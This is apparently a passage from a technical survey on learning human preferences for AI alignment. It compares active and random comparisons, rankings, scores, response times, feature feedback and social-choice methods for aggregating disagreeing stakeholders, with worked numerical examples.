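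Active selection also has drawbacks that random selection avoids. In the *ActiveDPO* experiments, the effect of a set of comparisons depended substantially on which language model was used to select it, so a developer who switches models may get less from the old data. A selection rule can also favour the wrong pairs. *ActiveDPO* scores each pair by its gradient, which indicates how much training on that pair would change the model. Longer replies tend to have larger gradients, so the method has to rescale the gradients to avoid simply choosing long replies.

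### Tests on control tasks

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared actively chosen questions with random ones on 12 simulated tasks, including running, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and navigating a maze. Each question showed two short clips of behaviour and asked which was better. The learner started with eight answers and could ask 60 more questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A simulated person answered according to the Bradley–Terry model and made mistakes on roughly 5–15% of pairs.

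The reward model was a small neural network. To choose questions, the learner must estimate which other networks would fit the answers about as well, and Zhou and Biyik tried five ways of doing this. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, maintains a Gaussian distribution over the network's parameters in a space of only 200 dimensions and updates it after every answer. The table shows how much better the model predicted new comparisons, averaged over the course of learning, when questions were chosen actively rather than at random.

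| Way of estimating uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active questions helped the ensemble most, but PreferenceEKF still predicted better. When both used active questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher. Active questions added only 0.01 to its score, so even with random questions it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active ones. Switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF therefore improved predictions more than choosing the ensemble's questions did.

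These results also depended on choosing questions by *expected information gain*, which is the learner's uncertainty about an answer minus the part that would remain even if it knew the reward function. A pair the person likes equally scores low if the learner already knows this. Zhou and Biyik also tried asking about the pair with the least predictable answer, and about the pair on which the plausible networks disagreed most. With either rule, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling each did no better than with random questions.

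Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with labels that another research group had crowdsourced from real people. Averaged over the 12 tasks, active questions didn't beat random ones for any of the five methods, and none of the methods predicted the labels well. They suspect that the labels mix the preferences of different people, while every method assumes that the labels come from a single person.

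Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour in the simulated tasks either. Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on recorded behaviour. The policies performed about equally well whichever method had supplied the reward, and as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. This may be because an algorithm trained on recordings of expert behaviour can do well by imitating the experts and largely ignoring the reward. Zhao and Jun didn't train a language model on their learned rewards, so their study doesn't show how much a more accurate reward model would improve one.

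## What do rankings, scores, explanations and group verdicts add?

A label or a comparison reveals at most one bit. A tenant who ranks five flats from best to worst can answer in 5! = 120 ways, so her ranking can reveal up to log₂120 ≈ 6.9 bits. A score, a reason or the time she takes to choose can also give the learner more information than her choice alone. But some of the extra information isn't about her weights, and harder questions take longer to answer and may lead to more mistakes.

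### Ranking several options

If the tenant makes no mistakes, her ranking of five flats gives the learner the same information as sorting them by comparisons, which takes up to seven questions. By the counting bound, ranking K options at a time reduces the minimum number of questions by at most a factor of log₂(K!).

The usual model for people who make mistakes is *Plackett–Luce*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all K options, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking an option with utility u is proportional to e^u. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

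We can use Fisher information to calculate how many independent comparisons a ranking is worth. If five flats are nearly tied, ranking them is worth about 5.4 comparisons, although it puts ten pairs in order. For K nearly tied flats, the figure is 2(K − H), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, so a ranking of ten flats is worth about 14 comparisons. Most of this information comes from ranking all the flats, because picking only the best of K is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which is 1.6 for five flats and always below 2.

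Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that when people pick the best of several options, the error shrinks at the same rate as with pairs. The number of options shown changes only the constant. They assume this number is small, since psychologists advise showing people no more than about seven options at once.

Known bounds make full rankings look worse than pairs. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) bounds the total squared error in the estimated utility differences between all pairs in a list. After n rankings of K options, the bound is on the order of K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ))/n. Going from two options to five multiplies K⁶ by 244. A factor of about K² arises because longer lists contain more pairs. The remaining K⁴ comes from a bound by Zhu and colleagues, which Mukherjee and colleagues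 say may not be tight. A learner could avoid the K⁴ by keeping one random pair from each ranking and ignoring the rest, because under the Plackett–Luce model the order of any pair follows the Bradley–Terry model. The K⁴ therefore seems to come from the proof rather than from a weakness of rankings.

The paper's main contribution is a method for choosing which lists to show. It extends D-optimal design from single items to lists, and the learner can compute the whole design before anyone answers. With d features, the design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, or 55 for ten features, even if the pool contains millions. As with pairs, the method helps most when only a few lists are informative.

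One test used a pool of 2,000 questions, each with five answers written by language models. The design ordered the answers as accurately after 150 rankings as the next-best method did after 500. The rankings came from a Plackett–Luce model fitted to the dataset, so the test doesn't show how well people rank five long answers. Mukherjee and colleagues believe their design is near-optimal but have no matching lower bound.

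### Scores against comparisons

If a tenant could report her utility for a flat exactly, the learner could find her d weights by solving d equations, one for each of d suitably varied flats. Comparisons can only narrow down the possible weights. Scores also show how strong a preference is, and the higher of two scores shows which flat she prefers. Exact scores therefore seem at least as useful as comparisons.

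Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The tagline and search tasks have no correct answers, so for those the table shows how often workers disagreed.

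| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
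| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had a lower error rate in six of the seven tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first. Workers also finished the comparison version sooner, but that doesn't mean a comparison is quicker than a score. According to the first version of the study, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, workers gave half as many answers, which would account for most of the time saved.

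When answers are spread evenly over M items, the average squared error per item is proportional to M/n after n answers, for both scores and comparisons. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the items vary, but not on M or n. The proven constants are too loose to show which format is better in most cases. Suppose true qualities lie between −1 and 1, and the noise in comparisons has a standard deviation of 1. The 2014 bounds then guarantee that comparisons are better only if the variance of the noise in scores is above about 10,000, and that scores are better only if it is below about 1/56,000.

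For items of similar quality, the usual large-sample approximation implies that the learner needs 57% more comparisons than scores if a direct comparison is as noisy as the difference between two scores. The learner needs equal numbers of each when the noise in direct comparisons is about 20% smaller. If qualities vary more widely, scores do better, because the results of many comparisons become predictable.

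Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a slightly lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). The two formats had almost equal error for spelling mistakes. Comparisons ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks.

Scores place each item on a scale directly, whereas comparisons only relate items to each other. If workers compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, errors build up along the chain, and the total squared error grows at least as fast as M³/n. Comparing every item with one fixed item keeps the error on the order of M²/n. However, comparisons avoid the inconsistency that arises when some people score generously and others harshly.

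The 2014 paper advises designers to first measure the noise in both formats, using a few questions with known answers. Questions about preferences have no known answers, but a designer could ask a tenant some of them twice and see how often her replies change.

### Response times

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping a product may be closer to buying it.

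The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology describes a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence moves towards the better option at an average speed equal to the utility difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two limits. If we ignore the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If we record them, we can calculate the strength of a preference:

utility difference = constant × (average choice) / (average decision time).

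Here a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and the constant depends on how cautious the person is. The table applies formulas from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) to a tenant who takes ten seconds on average to choose between two options they like equally.

| Utility difference | Picks the better flat | Average decision time | Untimed answers worth one timed answer |
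|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 s | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 s | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 s | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.8 s | 6.8 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.3 s | 34 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a difference of 4 from one of 6, but the decision times differ by almost a third. Recording decision times therefore changes which questions are worth asking. In the previous section, comparing flats that differ by 50 m² gave only 0.17 units of information. With the decision time, the same comparison gives about 2.5, and larger differences give still more.

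A learner rarely sees the same random pair twice, so it can't average the response times for each pair. Sawarni and colleagues first fit a rough model to the choices and use it to predict the average time for every pair. They then refit the model to the choices and times together, with a method that is insensitive to small errors in the predicted times. As utilities grow, the variance of the estimate increases exponentially if it uses choices alone, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. The 2024 paper lets the learner choose its pairs and limits the total time instead of the number of questions. In simulations based on three real datasets, response times made the learner better at finding the best option.

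*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision-making. It notes that researchers can recover response times from the time stamps recorded in many old experiments. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that adapts to a new person by reading examples in its prompt. It proves that choices alone don't always make this adaptation possible, but that choices with response times do if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

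Recording response times takes no extra effort from the person, but the recorded time includes reading as well as deciding. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known in their main analysis. That assumption is more plausible for pictures than for text, where reading time may depend on the passage. If a person needs a minute to read two long replies, a 1.5-second difference in decision time is hard to detect. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses response times to measure preference strength, cautions that the relationship is complex.

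### Naming the feature that matters

An ethics officer who rejects a request can often say what is wrong with it. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020), the learner predicts a verdict for each new request and cites an earlier request with that verdict as its justification. If the prediction is wrong, the officer gives the right verdict and points out a feature that the new request has and the earlier one lacks, such as records that contain names. She can do this without stating her whole rule.

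Suppose the hospital records 10,000 yes/no features and the officer requires three of them. There are about 167 billion possible lists of three, so even with perfectly chosen yes/no questions, the learner needs at least 38 answers to identify her list. If she gives reasons, three answers are enough. The learner starts with one accepted request and accepts each new request unless that request lacks a feature she has named. Each mistake reveals another required feature, so the learner makes at most three mistakes.

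Reasons do less to reduce the factor of 1/ε, because the learner still has to wait for informative requests. If the requests are random and ε = δ = 0.05, the officer has to check 124 predictions and explain at most three of them. With labels alone, the finite-class bound is 577 requests.

Dasgupta and Sabato consider cases that fall into m groups. Cases in a group have the same verdict, and a single feature separates any two groups with different verdicts. The learner keeps a rule for each group it has seen, and after each mistake it either starts a new rule or adds a feature to an existing one. It has at most m rules with at most m − 1 features each, so it makes at most m² mistakes, however many features exist. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

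A person may also make exceptions that don't fit the groups. Treating each exception as a separate group can make the number of groups grow with the number of features. The paper's robust algorithm changes a rule only after several mistakes point to the same feature, and it deletes rules that accumulate too many conflicting reasons. With five groups, three exceptions, each with a different reason, raise its mistake bound from 30 to 104.

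In theory, a reason can teach a learner more than any number of labels. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives a class of rules that a learner can master after one mistake if it receives reasons, but on which it can make infinitely many mistakes if it receives only labels. For example, if an officer says she rejected a request because its risk was above 3.2%, she reveals her limit in one reply. With labels alone, an adversary who picks each request can keep choosing risks that the learner is still unsure about.

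This advantage can disappear when the person makes mistakes. A class that can be learned from correct labels can still be learned when some labels are wrong, in the sense that the learner's average number of mistakes approaches that of the best rule. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that with reasons, this is true of some classes but not others, even among classes that need only a few reasons when all of them are correct.

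### Joint verdicts

Zhang and Conitzer propose having three people agree on a verdict. They cite earlier work on deliberation in small groups but give no guarantee for the proposal. We can still use their model to work out what a discussion would have to achieve.

Suppose three people each judge a case correctly with probability 0.6, independently of one another, and then discuss it. If the discussion always ends with the majority view, the group is right 64.8% of the time. That is 14.8 percentage points better than a coin toss, compared with 10 for one person, so the learner needs about 2.2 times fewer verdicts. But each verdict takes three people, so the total number of people rises by 37%. Asking the three separately would be better, since the learner can always work out the majority from their answers.

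A joint verdict needs fewer people than separate answers only if discussion makes the group right more than about 67.3% of the time. This could happen if one person points out something the others have missed, such as a way to identify patients from admission dates. If the group always adopts the most confident person's answer, it is right only 60% of the time, and the hospital needs three times as many people as with separate answers.

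Zhang and Conitzer's lower bound on the number of people might not apply when people discuss their judgments, because discussion can change the rules that the bound treats as fixed. Discussion can also spread one person's mistake to the others, and the learner then receives a unanimous verdict with no sign of the original disagreement.

### Whole requirements

A stakeholder may find it more natural to state a requirement than to judge cases. In *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of cases and the highest acceptable average loss. A hospital might require its policy to release records in at most 1% of requests that lack consent, and to refuse at most 10% of requests from approved universities. Doing unusually well on one requirement doesn't make up for failing the other.

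The paper calls this framework *Aligned-PAC learning*. The question is whether a model that meets sampled requirements will also meet new ones. Sample complexity therefore covers both the number of requirements and the number of cases used to test them.

Suppose a developer has trained a model on some requirements and wants to know how much worse it does on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this by squaring the amount by which the loss exceeds each requirement's threshold and averaging over requirements. To estimate the gap between new and training requirements to within ε, the developer needs on the order of ε⁻² log(1/δ) new requirements, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With ε = δ = 0.05, the simplest method takes about 14,000 new requirements and 560,000 cases. A more elaborate method reduces the number of cases from order ε⁻³ to order ε⁻² by testing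 most requirements on very few cases and using larger samples only to correct the resulting bias.

A pass/fail check takes much less testing, with a number of requirements proportional to log(1/δ)/ε. The developer draws 120 requirements and tests the model on 35 cases from each, or 4,200 cases in total. If the model misses more than 5% of all requirements by over 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120. Checking whether a failure rate is above a limit takes fewer samples than estimating the rate when failures are common, which also explains the difference between 199 and 8,500 requests in the first section. The check can reject a good model, because a model that only just meets a requirement may fail it by chance.

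These numbers apply to a model that the developer fixed before the test. It is still an open question how many requirements a learner needs to find a good model, except for a finite class, where a union bound gives an answer if the learner can measure every loss exactly. For the hospital's 1,024 possible lists, the answer is again about 8,500, but these are requirements instead of labelled requests. The paper has no useful bound for large neural networks. Its algorithm meets all the training requirements under certain assumptions, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will meet new ones.

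Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements from a description of the intended behaviour, and they do not treat requirements as questions to put to people. A hospital could instead ask 120 randomly chosen stakeholders for one requirement each, and the pass/fail guarantee would then cover the requirements of stakeholders in general. But each person would have to specify a measurable loss, a set of cases and a threshold, which is much harder than saying which of two requests is more acceptable.

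## What do richer queries change when stakeholders disagree?

A learner that chooses its questions well can find one person's rule from far fewer answers than it would need with random cases. Zhang and Conitzer state an informal theorem that extends this result to a panel. The learner runs an active learning algorithm on each person separately, then labels every case by a majority vote of the learned rules. This recovers the correct rule with high probability under the same conditions as their voting method for random cases.

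### Fewer answers per person, but not fewer people

In an earlier hospital example with random cases, voting took 305 people who gave 327 answers each, or about 100,000 answers in total. A learner that chooses its cases can instead show everyone the ten requests that each lack one feature, which reduces the total to 3,050. It still needs 305 people, because both methods reveal one list per person and the vote needs 305 lists.

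No other kind of question removes this limit, because Zhang and Conitzer's lower bound on the number of people assumes that the learner already knows everyone's rule. Recruitment therefore makes up a larger share of the cost as questions improve. If recruiting someone costs as much as 20 answers, choosing the cases cuts the total cost from the equivalent of about 106,000 answers to 9,150, and recruitment makes up two-thirds of the remaining cost.

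Chosen questions can still make the smallest possible panel practical. In the exam with 101 questions and a noise rate of 0.5, one random verdict from each of 9,600 people was enough, and the smallest possible panel was 39 judges. To learn a judge's key, the learner can start with a paper the judge passes and use binary search to find how many answers, reversed in order, make the judge fail it. This takes about eight verdicts. With one fewer answer reversed, the paper passes by a single mark. The learner then reverses each of the other 100 answers on its own. If the judge fails the paper, the answer before that reversal was right according to their key, and otherwise it was wrong.

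This takes 108 verdicts per judge, or about 4,200 in total from 39 judges. With random papers, the finite-class bound requires nearly a thousand verdicts per judge.

### What a pooled utility represents

These savings assume there is one correct rule. Suppose a housing association must choose one of three designs for a new block, and its tenants want different things. Of these tenants, 55% rank the designs A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The association asks random tenants about random pairs and fits a single Bradley–Terry utility to all the answers. The fitted model ranks B first and predicts that 63% of tenants prefer B to A, when 55% actually prefer A to B.

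If all pairs are equally common and the utilities can take any values, the fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random person prefers the option to a random alternative. The Borda counts are 72.5% for B, 55% for A and 22.5% for C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation produces the same ordering.

B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the outcome depends on which pairs the association asks about. If the association leaves out C, which no tenant prefers to B, A comes first.

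A pooled utility also isn't the average of people's utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that this average is impossible to learn from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 40% of tenants prefer flat A to flat B by 6 units of utility, and the other 60% prefer B by 1.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their answers split about 50–50, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though A's average utility is 1.44 higher.

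### Losing a unanimous preference

Requiring the pooled utility to be a weighted sum of features can cause further problems. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests such utilities against two standards from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the learned utility ranks the preferred option higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the learned ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some choice of weights produces a ranking that does.

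They prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry utility can violate both standards, even if the learner has everyone's complete ranking. The same is true of a wide family of similar methods. The table follows their construction, with size and quiet measured relative to design 6. The first group makes up 60% of tenants and gives quiet three times the weight of size. The second group wants smaller flats and doesn't care about noise. Everyone ranks the designs without mistakes.

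| Design | Size | Quiet | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Pooled utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every tenant prefers design 5 to design 6, but the pooled utility ranks design 6 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, large differences in utility should produce lopsided answers, but here the answers split 60–40 on almost every pair, whether the designs are similar or very different. Size alone accounts for most of that split, so the fitted weight is 0.22 for size and only 0.09 for quiet. Design 5 is slightly smaller and slightly quieter than design 6, and with these weights the loss of space outweighs the gain in quiet.

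Requiring a weighted sum causes this failure. Without that requirement, the fit would rank the designs by Borda count, which always respects unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that chooses weights using only the winner of each majority vote can also contradict a unanimous preference.

One proposed rule meets both standards. It scores each option by the number of other options it beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring option that some set of weights could put in that place without contradicting any unanimous preference.

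The learner can estimate majorities by sampling. If tenants split at least 60–40 on every pair of the six designs, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 4,300 answers are enough to get all 15 majorities right with 95% confidence. The learner can't confirm that a preference is unanimous without asking everyone. If 59 random tenants agree, it can be 95% confident only that at least 95% of all tenants do. It can instead estimate each tenant's weights and work out their whole ranking. Efficient questions for individuals help again here.

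### What one answer per person cannot show

A 50–50 split could mean that every tenant wavers between two designs, that half firmly prefer one and half the other, or that nobody has a preference and people choose only because the form makes them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous answers cannot distinguish these cases, however many the learner collects. The association needs to know which case it faces, because it should average out noise, but firm disagreement may call for different designs for different people.

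Asking people the same question twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. Suppose 70% of answers favour design A, so two random tenants give different answers 42% of the time. If tenants who are asked twice also change their answer 42% of the time, the disagreement is all noise. If they never change their answer, the disagreement is all lasting, and if they change it 22% of the time, about half the disagreement is lasting. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference.

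Saravanan and colleagues' bound requires many more answers than their simulations needed. Suppose the learner must classify ten questions in this way with 95% confidence, and each measured quantity is at least 0.2 from the threshold that separates the cases. For each question, the bound then requires about 22,700 single answers, 5,700 people who answer twice, and 355 who may decline. In the simulations, 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough for reliable results. The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's preferences. A tenant who repeats the first answer from memory will appear to hold a firm view even if they don't.

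One answer from each person also can't show which preferences go together. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example with four options. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Every comparison gets the same proportion of each answer in both populations, and so does every request to rank three of the options. Asking each person to compare both A with B and C with D distinguishes the populations, because people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but D to C in the second.

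*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument about hidden groups in preference data for language models and uses it to support collecting ternary or otherwise richer feedback. In the example with four options, showing people a third option wouldn't help, but asking the same person a second question would.

Learning which types of people exist takes fewer answers per person than learning which type someone belongs to. Suppose two types of tenant disagree on every pair the learner asks about, and each tenant gives their type's answer 80% of the time. The learner needs seven answers from a tenant to classify them correctly at least 95% of the time. With enough tenants, it can learn that the two types exist from two answers per tenant.

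### A few prototypes and a short list of weights

Learning a separate utility for each person from scratch takes many answers from each of them. People's preferences often have a lot in common, so the learner can estimate the common part from everyone's answers together. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person's ideal option is a weighted mix of K prototypes. The prototypes, and a measure of how similar options are, are learned from all the data, so the learner then has to find only K weights for each person.

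With N people who each answer q questions about randomly drawn pairs with d features, the excess error is at most on the order of

√((d² + Kd + KN) / (Nq)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The table applies this to d = 100 features and K = 5 prototypes. The number of answers per person is the last column divided by ε², ignoring constants and logarithms.

| People | Share of the cost of the common part | Cost of a person's own weights | Total per person |
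|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 5 | 6.05 |

*One for All* (2022) also learns a common measure of similarity but gives each person an unrestricted ideal point. On the same scale, it needs about 200 answers per person with 100 people and about 100 with 10,000 people. Prototypes therefore reduce the answers needed per person by about 45% with 100 people and about 94% with 10,000. With either method, each person has to answer fewer questions as more people are added.

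For someone who wasn't in the original data, the bound on the excess error is on the order of √((d² + dK²)/N) + √(K/q). More answers from the new person reduce only the second term. The first term comes from errors in the prototypes, and reducing it to 0.05 in this example takes about five million people, again ignoring constants.

The method did much better than this in practice. Chen and colleagues tested it on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. After 10 answers from each new person, it predicted 92% of their other choices, compared with 55% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. However, the preferences in this dataset were artificial. The majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority always preferred the shorter one, so in principle a single comparison is enough to tell which group someone is in.

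In another test, which used people's real choices between generated images, a single prototype was enough to outperform the best existing method. Chen and colleagues suggest that datasets of this kind contain little disagreement because annotators follow strict instructions about what to prefer. When they added colour filters that one simulated group liked and another disliked, the method with several prototypes predicted 95% of choices and a single utility predicted 75%.

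Someone must also choose the number of prototypes. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice as a trade-off between representing each person well and keeping the groups distinct. Its method allows anything from one value system for the whole society to one per person. Prototypes also can't represent someone whose preferences don't match any mix of the prototypes.

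### How to weigh one person against another

Even if the association knew every tenant's utility exactly, it would still need a way to combine them. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, learn this from a decision-maker's choices. They assume that the decision-maker judges each option by a *power mean* of people's utilities,

(w₁u₁^p + … + w_N u_N^p)^(1/p),

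where the weights w add up to 1. When p is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, people who are badly off count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person counts.

For example, one policy might give two people utilities of 9 and 1, while another gives each of them 4. With equal weights, a decision-maker with p = 1 compares averages of 5 and 4 and chooses the first policy. One who considers only the worse-off person chooses the second. The two policies tie when p is 0.5, so a decision-maker's choice shows whether their p is above or below 0.5.

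A preference between two policies can switch several times as p rises, and more often when more people are involved. The VC dimension therefore grows as the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and roughly in proportion to the number of people if the learner must find the weights too. For 18 people, Pardeshi and colleagues' upper bounds on the VC dimension are about 10 with known weights and 608 with unknown weights. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, these bounds correspond to about 270 and 12,000 random comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If a fixed 20% of answers are wrong, the bound on the number of comparisons is 2.8 times as large.

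Pardeshi and colleagues consider only random comparisons, but their proof that the power mean never falls as p rises implies that chosen comparisons can do much better. The learner can repeatedly ask the decision-maker to choose between the policy with utilities of 9 and 1 and one that gives both people the same amount, changing that amount each time. The value of the equal policy doesn't depend on p, so the preference switches only once as the amount rises. Seven answers, each halving the initial range of 1 to 9, locate the amount at which it switches to within 0.06, and p can be calculated from that amount. This assumes that the learner knows the weights and can make up policies.

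Here the decision-maker answers the questions, and the method takes the other people's utilities as given. Pardeshi and colleagues tested it with utilities that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people involved in distributing donated food. They simulated the decision-maker, so the test shows that the algorithm can recover a known welfare function, but not that real officials have one of this form.

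If utilities learned from comparisons are averaged, people who answer more consistently would count for more, even though they may not have more at stake. This is because more consistent answers imply larger utility differences under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Options that everyone accepts

Some decisions go ahead only if every stakeholder agrees. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) ask how many yes/no questions it takes to find an acceptable plan or show that none exists. A plan may be a *lottery*, which uses each of several options with some probability. For example, a hospital could send 90% of requests through a fast procedure and 10% through a stricter one. Each person accepts a lottery if its average utility for them reaches their minimum.

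In one of their examples, three people consider three options.

| Person | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | 25–60–15 lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each of the three options has at least one stakeholder who rejects it, but every stakeholder accepts a lottery that picks the first 25% of the time, the second 60% and the third 15%.

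The learner doesn't see these utilities. To find out which lotteries a person accepts, it first asks about each option alone. It then mixes an option they accept with one they reject, and uses binary search to find the mix at which their answer changes. Person 1 accepts options 1 and 2 but rejects option 3. She accepts a mix of options 1 and 3 when at least half of it is option 1, and a mix of options 2 and 3 only when all of it is option 2. So she accepts a lottery exactly when twice the share of option 1 plus the share of option 2 is at least 1. With M options, this takes on the order of M log(1/ε) answers, where ε is the precision of the utilities (0.1 here).

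The learner can avoid learning everyone's full requirement by proposing a lottery and asking each person whether they accept it. If someone refuses, it learns that person's full requirement, finds a lottery that meets every requirement learned so far, and asks again. If no lottery meets them all, no plan can satisfy everyone. For N people and M options, this takes at most on the order of N² + NM log(1/ε) answers. A randomised version learns the full requirements of only about M³ log N people on average. With 10,000 people and three options, that is about 250 people, ignoring constants.

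Few requirements matter because lotteries over M options have only M − 1 dimensions. By Helly's theorem, if no lottery satisfies everyone, then some group of at most M people has incompatible requirements. The learner still has to ask nearly everyone at least once, since anyone it skips might reject the chosen lottery. Choo and colleagues prove that the number of answers must grow in proportion to N, the number of people. By contrast, the number needed to learn a majority view doesn't depend on population size.

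A designer who can accept less than unanimity can choose a lottery first and then test it on 59 random people, as with the tenants' unanimous preference. Finding the lottery that the most people accept is harder. Choo and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even if the learner knows everyone's utilities, so probably no efficient algorithm exists.

The bounds assume that people always answer correctly, which is doubtful here because binary search leads to lotteries whose utility is close to a person's minimum.

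### Probabilities in proportion to support

A lottery can also divide influence without requiring unanimity. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to choose each option with a probability close to the share of people who like it best. In the three-design example, the association would pick A 55% of the time and B 45%, whereas maximizing pooled utility would always lead it to pick B. A lottery suits repeated decisions, such as a language model's replies, better than a one-time choice such as a building design.

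Comparisons don't always reveal these shares. Suppose people split 50–50 on every pair of three options, A, B and C. Their first choices might be divided equally among the three. But the comparison data would be the same if half the people ranked them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, and then nobody would put B first.

But comparisons do limit the share of people who can like each option best. If 70% of people prefer another option to A, at most 30% can like A best. Kim and colleagues give each option a probability proportional to its lowest percentage of support against any rival. For the three designs, this gives exactly 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C. When every pair splits 50–50, each option gets a third, so if half the population likes one option best, that group gets only two-thirds of its share. No method that uses only comparisons could guarantee more, because some option must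 get a probability of at most a third, and half the people may like that option best.

The learner can solve this problem by asking people for their favourite option, which lets it estimate the shares directly. For 20 options, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,340 people are enough to estimate every share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Estimating all 190 pairwise results equally well takes about 340,000 answers and still only bounds the shares. Even if people could answer only comparisons, each of the 1,340 could find their favourite through a knockout tournament of 19 comparisons, for a total of about 25,000 answers. Several answers from the same person are therefore more informative here than the same number from different people.

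Proportional choice pleases fewer people on average. Kim and colleagues compared it with a pooled utility, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The pooled utility picked a film that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but gave some groups no chance of getting their favourite. The proportional method picked a preferred film only 60% of the time, but gave every group at least 49% of its share. Some conflict is unavoidable, because if a majority prefers one option to each of the others, a rule that always picks that option never gives people who like another one best their favourite.

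### Choosing whom to ask

Most active methods choose the question but pick the annotator at random. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose the question and the annotator together. It assumes that an annotator's expertise varies by subject. In its experiments, choosing both worked better than choosing only the questions, only the annotators, or choosing at random.

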